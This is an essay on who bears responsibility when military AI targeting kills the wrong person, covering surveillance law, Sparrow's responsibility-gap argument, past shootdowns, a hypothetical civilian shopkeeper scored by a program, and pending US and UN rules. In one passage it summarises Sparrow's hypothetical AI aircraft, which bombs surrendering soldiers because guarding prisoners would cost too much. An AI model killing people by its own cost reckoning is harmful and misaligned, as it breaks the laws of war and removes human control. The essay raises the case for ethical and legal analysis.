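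The rules give agencies much discretion over how they analyse bought data. A 2024 framework for the intelligence community promises extra protection for sensitive data, but lets each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" amount of information about Americans and which safeguards to apply. According to Just Security, NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, says that AI use must respect civil liberties but does not specify how. In September 2026 the intelligence community published its first report on its data purchases. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that law enforcement agencies should have to disclose their purchases too.

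American law limits agencies' power to score people for their opinions. The First Amendment protects criticism of the government, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise that right, though with a broad exception for law enforcement. An agency that ranked residents only by how much they disliked the president would probably break the law. It would have a better chance of justifying the same ranking if it claimed to be looking for crime or foreign influence. Just Security warns that a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism makes such claims easier, by calling for investigations of organisations and funders that support a range of supposedly "anti-fascist" views.

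Outsiders can't easily tell how often agencies cross that line. The FBI conducted "assessments" of more than 1,000 news outlets, officeholders and religious organisations, according to a restricted government report described in the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*. Assessments need no warrant and can include searches of commercial databases. The number alone doesn't show why the FBI opened them.

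Some suppliers have added their own limits. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with bought data. That goes further than current law on buying data. But the word "deliberate" could still allow analysis of a huge foreign dataset that happens to include Americans.

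In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. Similar legislation is pending.

Lawmakers are also arguing about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans. The dispute is partly about whether agencies should need a warrant to search for those messages. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, have been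 pushing to renew it before the new Congress meets. The warrant proposal would protect only Americans, so it wouldn't help a Pakistani whose phone data resembles a courier's. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad either.

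## Who answers for a wrongful death, and what rules would require

American law gives little protection to a foreigner whose phone records resemble a militant's before anyone acts on the resemblance. If a machine then kills him by mistake, his family may also struggle to hold anyone accountable for his death. Some philosophers think such cases can leave a responsibility gap, where a machine has wrongfully killed someone but nobody can fairly be blamed.

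### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, set out the best-known version in a 2007 paper called *Killer Robots*. He imagined an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may fight only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
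2. It is unfair to blame the programmers for what the aircraft did.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander who sent it.
4. Blaming the aircraft itself makes no sense.
5. The army therefore may not use it.

The first premise is about respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks an army owes the people it kills at least someone who accepts responsibility for killing them.

He gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. First, if they warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army chose to take that risk. Second, a machine that learns from experience will do things its makers could not have predicted, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

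A commander normally answers for a shell that goes astray, because he ordered the barrage knowing that some would. Sparrow thinks this stops being fair once a machine chooses its own targets, since the commander's orders no longer determine whom it attacks. The machine cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes his own choices in battle but is too young to bear full blame for them.

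Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine that makes choices nobody controls but is too simple to be held responsible for them, and it is doubtful that any current weapon fits that description. A drone that mistakes a farm vehicle for a military truck has failed at its task, and people have long known how to assign blame for faulty weapons. But current recognition software shares some of the unpredictability of Sparrow's aircraft, because its makers often can't tell in advance which particular object it will misidentify.

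### The commander and the state

The most direct reply is that somebody decided to use the weapon. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. If a commander releases a weapon whose behaviour he can't predict, that is a reason to blame him.

This works well when the risk was unreasonable. Suppose instead that long testing shows a drone attacks the wrong person less often than soldiers do, a commander uses it carefully, and it still kills a farmer. It would be unfair to blame the commander for choosing the safer weapon, so there is still a gap in responsibility. But the same gap arises when a shell with a hidden defect hits a farmhouse, and few people conclude that armies may never fire shells. Sparrow's first premise therefore looks too strong. He can correctly answer that nobody hands a decision over to a shell,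 but it is hard to see why that should matter more than the number of people killed by mistake.

Lawyers often point to command responsibility, the doctrine that a commander is guilty of his troops' war crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. A drone has none, so there is no subordinate's crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine still applies if his troops use the drone to commit a crime, such as by sending it into a market they know is full of civilians. He can also be guilty because of his own orders.

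Holding the state responsible avoids the need to find a guilty person. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a Hague convention of 1907, which binds the United States, makes it liable to pay compensation when they break the laws of war. Families can rarely enforce this, because American courts usually refuse to hear claims about combat and a family's own government may not want to take up the case. A payment from taxpayers would not satisfy Sparrow, since he wanted a person to accept responsibility. Having to pay often enough could still push a government toward safer weapons.

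### The nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries that people will blame the wrong person. In her account, the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure he had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

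In a civilian case in 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

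Vasquez bore some blame because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had given her much the same job as the Patriot crews had in Iraq, which was to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over in the few seconds when it fails.

### A dead shopkeeper

A hypothetical shopkeeper sells groceries and phone credit in a country at war. Some of his customers are militants, who call to ask what he has in stock. He often changes handsets because he also sells them. A program scores him 75 out of 100.

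The army has been attacking people who score 80 or more. On Monday a general lowers the threshold to 70 because his staff have run out of targets. On Tuesday a lieutenant takes 20 seconds to check that the shopkeeper is a man, and approves him as a target. On Wednesday a captain loads a list of 40 approved targets into an autonomous drone and sends it to search a district where it will have no radio link. The drone recognises the shopkeeper outside his shop and kills him.

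The drone worked as designed when it found and killed a man on its list. The mistake was in the list, and each person involved knew only part of what was wrong with it.

| | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who built the program | In a test at the old threshold, a few per cent of those flagged were civilians | That the general would lower the threshold |
| General | One in five of the people added on Monday was probably a civilian | Which ones |
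| Lieutenant | The shopkeeper's name, sex and score | Why he scored 75, or that he would have been safe on Sunday |
| Captain | The lieutenant had approved all 40 people | That each approval took 20 seconds |

The general knew that the army was going to kill civilians, although nobody knew that the shopkeeper was one. Sparrow's gap seems real if a prosecutor asks who knew about the shopkeeper, so it would be better to ask who knew that the army would kill civilians. If the army attacks 100 of the people the general added, and each has a one in five chance of being a civilian, the chance that all 100 are militants is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion.

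Whether that makes him a criminal depends partly on the court. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused meant to bring about the result or was aware that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events." But in 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb commander Stanislav Galić, that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The general's calculations might meet even the International Criminal Court's stricter test for the campaign as a whole.

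His lawyer would insist on judging each attack separately. He would argue that the shopkeeper was probably a militant on the evidence available, and that no treaty sets the percentage of doubt at which an attacker must hold fire. This defence is much stronger than the other one he might raise, that commanders may lawfully accept some civilian deaths. The proportionality rule covers harm to bystanders, and the army aimed at the shopkeeper. It is uncertain how a court would rule on the stronger defence.

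The general would be even harder to convict if his analysts had never measured how many civilians the lower threshold would add. A prosecutor could then argue only that he should have known, which is negligence and generally not enough for a war crime, so the law in effect rewards commanders for not asking. A rule requiring the army to measure the errors at each threshold and report them to whoever sets it would prevent commanders from using ignorance as an excuse.

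The lieutenant is more exposed to blame than he deserves to be. At 20 seconds each, he approves 180 people an hour, and if one in ten is a civilian, 18 of those approvals are wrong. He may have known that the list contained errors, and he could have refused to work at that speed. But his superiors set the pace, told him the program was reliable and gave him nothing to check it against. His name is the only one next to the shopkeeper's in the file, so investigators who start with the death will reach him first and may never examine Monday's meeting.

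The captain relied on an approval he had no reason to doubt, as soldiers do with most orders, but he chose to send a drone that nobody could call back. A crew watching on a screen might have seen the shopkeeper serving customers all morning and begun to doubt that he was a target, although crews have also watched innocent people for hours and then killed them. The autonomous drone therefore removed a last chance to catch the error, but a crewed aircraft using the same list could also have killed him.

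Knowledge like the general's may matter in a real case. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) mentions reporting that American commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the attack on the school in Minab. If so, the warnings would be important evidence of recklessness, because they would show that somebody knew about the risk beforehand.

### What followed earlier mistakes

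Past accidents suggest that the shopkeeper's family should not expect a trial. Central Command found that the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had acted within the rules. After the American F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board faulted the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor. No court martial is publicly known to have followed either shootdown.

Nobody was tried for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 either. The Navy's inquiry did not recommend disciplining Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against issuing even a letter of censure to the officer who had coordinated the ship's air defence. Rogers kept his command until 1989. In 1990 he received the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's captain, with a citation that did not mention the airliner.

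Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid the families of the 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, about $250,000 for each death, without admitting legal liability.

These cases only partly support Elish. The operators nearest the failures were not punished, but hardly anyone else was either. However, early press reports wrongly blamed the Tornado's dead crew before anyone else was publicly blamed. Armed forces have reasons to protect their operators that Uber did not, since sailors who expect prison for an honest mistake may hesitate when a real missile is coming.

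Two attacks on the wrong buildings had somewhat firmer consequences. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They had helped choose the target, and the bomber's crew was not punished. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the American military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital, and the same reasoning would clear everyone in the shopkeeper's case.

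### Meaningful human control

Since 2013, campaigners have argued that a weapon should be unlawful unless it is under meaningful human control, which means that people understand and limit its use of force and can stop it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven added a condition that addresses Sparrow's argument. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Under this condition, an army that can't name such a person couldn't use the weapon.

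The captain's drone would fail the standard because he couldn't stop it. Suppose the army gives it a reliable radio link, so the captain can follow it on a map and call it back. He also understands how it recognises faces. If the standard covers only the weapon, the drone may now pass, and the shopkeeper still dies. To protect him, the standard must also cover the program, which would fail because the lieutenant couldn't explain any of its scores.

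### The Senate committee's bill

The most detailed American attempt at binding rules is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which it finished in June 2026. It would require that commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would require the Pentagon to:

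- let human operators supervise these systems, with a way to intervene or end an attack and a fail-safe that restores manual control
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets
- set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- test the systems in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts

The draft also forbids using AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

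The draft bill would write into law the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is vague in Directive 3000.09, and define it more fully. According to Just Security, an operator must be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and must understand the context in which the weapon operates. A drone that searches for targets without a link to its operator would have difficulty meeting this standard. The draft also bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, and unlike a similar bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, it does not let the defence secretary waive the ban.

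The targeting records would help most in the shopkeeper's case, provided that "logic" includes the threshold and the date it changed. Without those details, investigators would find only a score of 75 and a correctly completed approval. Just Security points out that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what the military must keep to reconstruct a decision. The incident repository might not include his death, because it is for failures and the drone worked as its designers intended.

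Another section would require a clear and accountable human chain of command for any use of force. A rival bill by Senator Adam Schiff is more specific and would make the Pentagon designate an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. That could close the accountability gap, since the commander would know before anyone dies that he will have to answer. But if the army designates the lieutenant, he could take the blame for failures he had little control over.

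The draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports. It would not protect people abroad. The Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

Good rules also need people to enforce them, but the draft assigns the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

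#### The House's version

The House took a looser approach, but its text covers the list more clearly. It would make the Pentagon rewrite Directive 3000.09 within a year to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The current directive leaves out such programs when they are not part of a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Clark, a Hudson Institute analyst, who points to the strike-planning software used in the Iran war and says the Pentagon would need "some kind of governance around those too".

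According to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defence bills (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the rewritten policy would also need procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. In the shopkeeper's case, those people might still be the lieutenant and the captain. The general authorised a threshold, and it is unclear whether that counts as authorising force.

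#### Where the bill stands

None of this is law yet. A vote to begin debating the committee's draft failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both. Negotiators can rewrite or drop any section, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that disagreements remained. Both chambers must still pass the bill and the president must sign it, so the committee's draft is only evidence of what some senators want.

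### The UN talks

A national law would bind only one country's army. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already restricts blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026 was the obvious time to begin formal negotiations. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

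The states did not agree to negotiate legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

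Two more years of drafting could produce definitions that a smaller group of states could take elsewhere, so campaigners may have been too harsh in calling the agreement empty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, after consensus talks under the same convention had disappointed them. Most countries joined the mine ban, but the United States, Russia and China never have. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out some of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

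#### The Red Cross's two bans

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and autonomous weapons that target human beings. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons, but it would limit what they target and where and how long they operate, and set rules for how people supervise them.

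These rules would barely affect Phalanx, because it attacks missiles and aircraft near a ship while a crew watches. They would ban the captain's drone, however accurate it was. Supporters of autonomous weapons object that the rules would also ban a drone that killed fewer bystanders than artillery does. The Red Cross replies, partly on moral grounds, that people should not leave a decision about someone's life to a machine. A ban on a whole class of weapon is also easier to check than a promise to use judgment.

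But if the captain had obeyed the ban and sent a crewed aircraft instead, its crew could have relied on the same list and killed the shopkeeper.

### The understanding between Trump and Xi

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

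An earlier agreement was narrower but firmer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Neither agreement includes a way to verify compliance, though a nuclear launch is at least a single, well-defined act.

"Involved" is a much weaker word than "control". The lieutenant was involved for 20 seconds, and a captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic before any missile appears is also involved in a sense, so it isn't clear that either military would have to change anything. The wording has one advantage over the UN talks, because "military decisions made with AI" could include the decision to put someone on a list.

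### Rules that miss the list

Most of these proposals are easier to apply to the drone than to the program that chose the shopkeeper.

| | Covers the drone? | Covers the scoring program? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | No | Pentagon policy, under revision |
| Senate committee's draft | Yes | Partly | None yet |
| House version | Yes | Yes | None yet |
| Red Cross proposal | Yes, bans it | No | None |
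| UN drafting | Yes | Probably not | Undecided |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Unclear | Possibly | None |

Even the directive's first "yes" is debatable. The lieutenant approved 40 particular people, so the Pentagon could call them a "specific target group" and class the drone as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from senior review. An unreliable list could then make the weapon look more tightly controlled than it is.

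The Senate draft is rated "partly" because its human-judgment rules cover AI used in targeting, but its ban on lethal force covers only autonomous weapons. Just Security warns that the Senate bills focus on the final decision to attack and do little about errors introduced earlier, when software helps develop and nominate targets. The bills also rely on the law of war, so they are poorly suited to killings outside armed conflict. Just Security puts the American attacks on suspected drug boats in that category.

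Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, find that legal debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid comparatively little attention to decision-support systems. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) partly blames AI companies, arguing that talk of fully autonomous weapons diverts attention from the targeting tools these companies are helping to build now. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians may gradually weaken as states accept a statistical output in place of a legal judgment.

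One practical reason for the imbalance is that inspectors can test a drone, whereas almost any software can influence an attack. A rule for everything that "materially influences" the use of force might cover a weather forecast, and Just Security itself sees little risk in an analyst using AI to sort satellite pictures that he then checks himself. A narrower rule could cover programs that score, rank or nominate people for attack. It would require the army to measure the errors in each band of scores, record every change of threshold and who ordered it, and show the reviewer why a person scored as he did. In the shopkeeper's case, investigators would then have a record that the general ordered Monday's change, along with the estimate that one in five of the people it added was a civilian.
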